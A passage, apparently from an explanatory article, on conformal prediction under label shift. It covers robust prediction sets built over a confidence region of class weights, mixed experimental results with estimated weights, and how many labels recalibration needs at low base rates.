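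The paper proposes building a confidence region for the weights and making the prediction sets large enough for every weight in it. In the example, the sets in the last column suffice up to a base rate of about 47%, so an interval from 35% to 45% would leave them unchanged, while one from 35% to 50% would put "ill" in every set. Even this guarantee is theoretical for now and doesn't cover the reported sets, because the paper's experiments search for the worst weights by random sampling, which can miss them.

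Experiments on predicting molecular properties give mixed support for estimated weights. *Conformal Prediction for Molecular Properties under Label Shift* (2026) finds that ordinary conformal prediction loses significant coverage, and that weights estimated by matrix inversion, regularised matrix inversion or maximum likelihood with bias-corrected scores restore it. *Split Conformal Prediction with Label-Shift-Adjusted Bayesian Scores* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that every method tested lost some coverage under stronger shifts, because the weights had to be estimated from the model's predicted labels.

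Weights for label shift also can't correct a change within the classes, such as one caused by a new scanner. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets* shows that no method can find the right cut-offs under every kind of shift without labels. With fresh labels, the operator can calibrate directly on the new population, but a 95% cut-off for ill patients requires at least 19 labeled ill patients. At a base rate of 1%, finding that many takes about 1,900 random labels.
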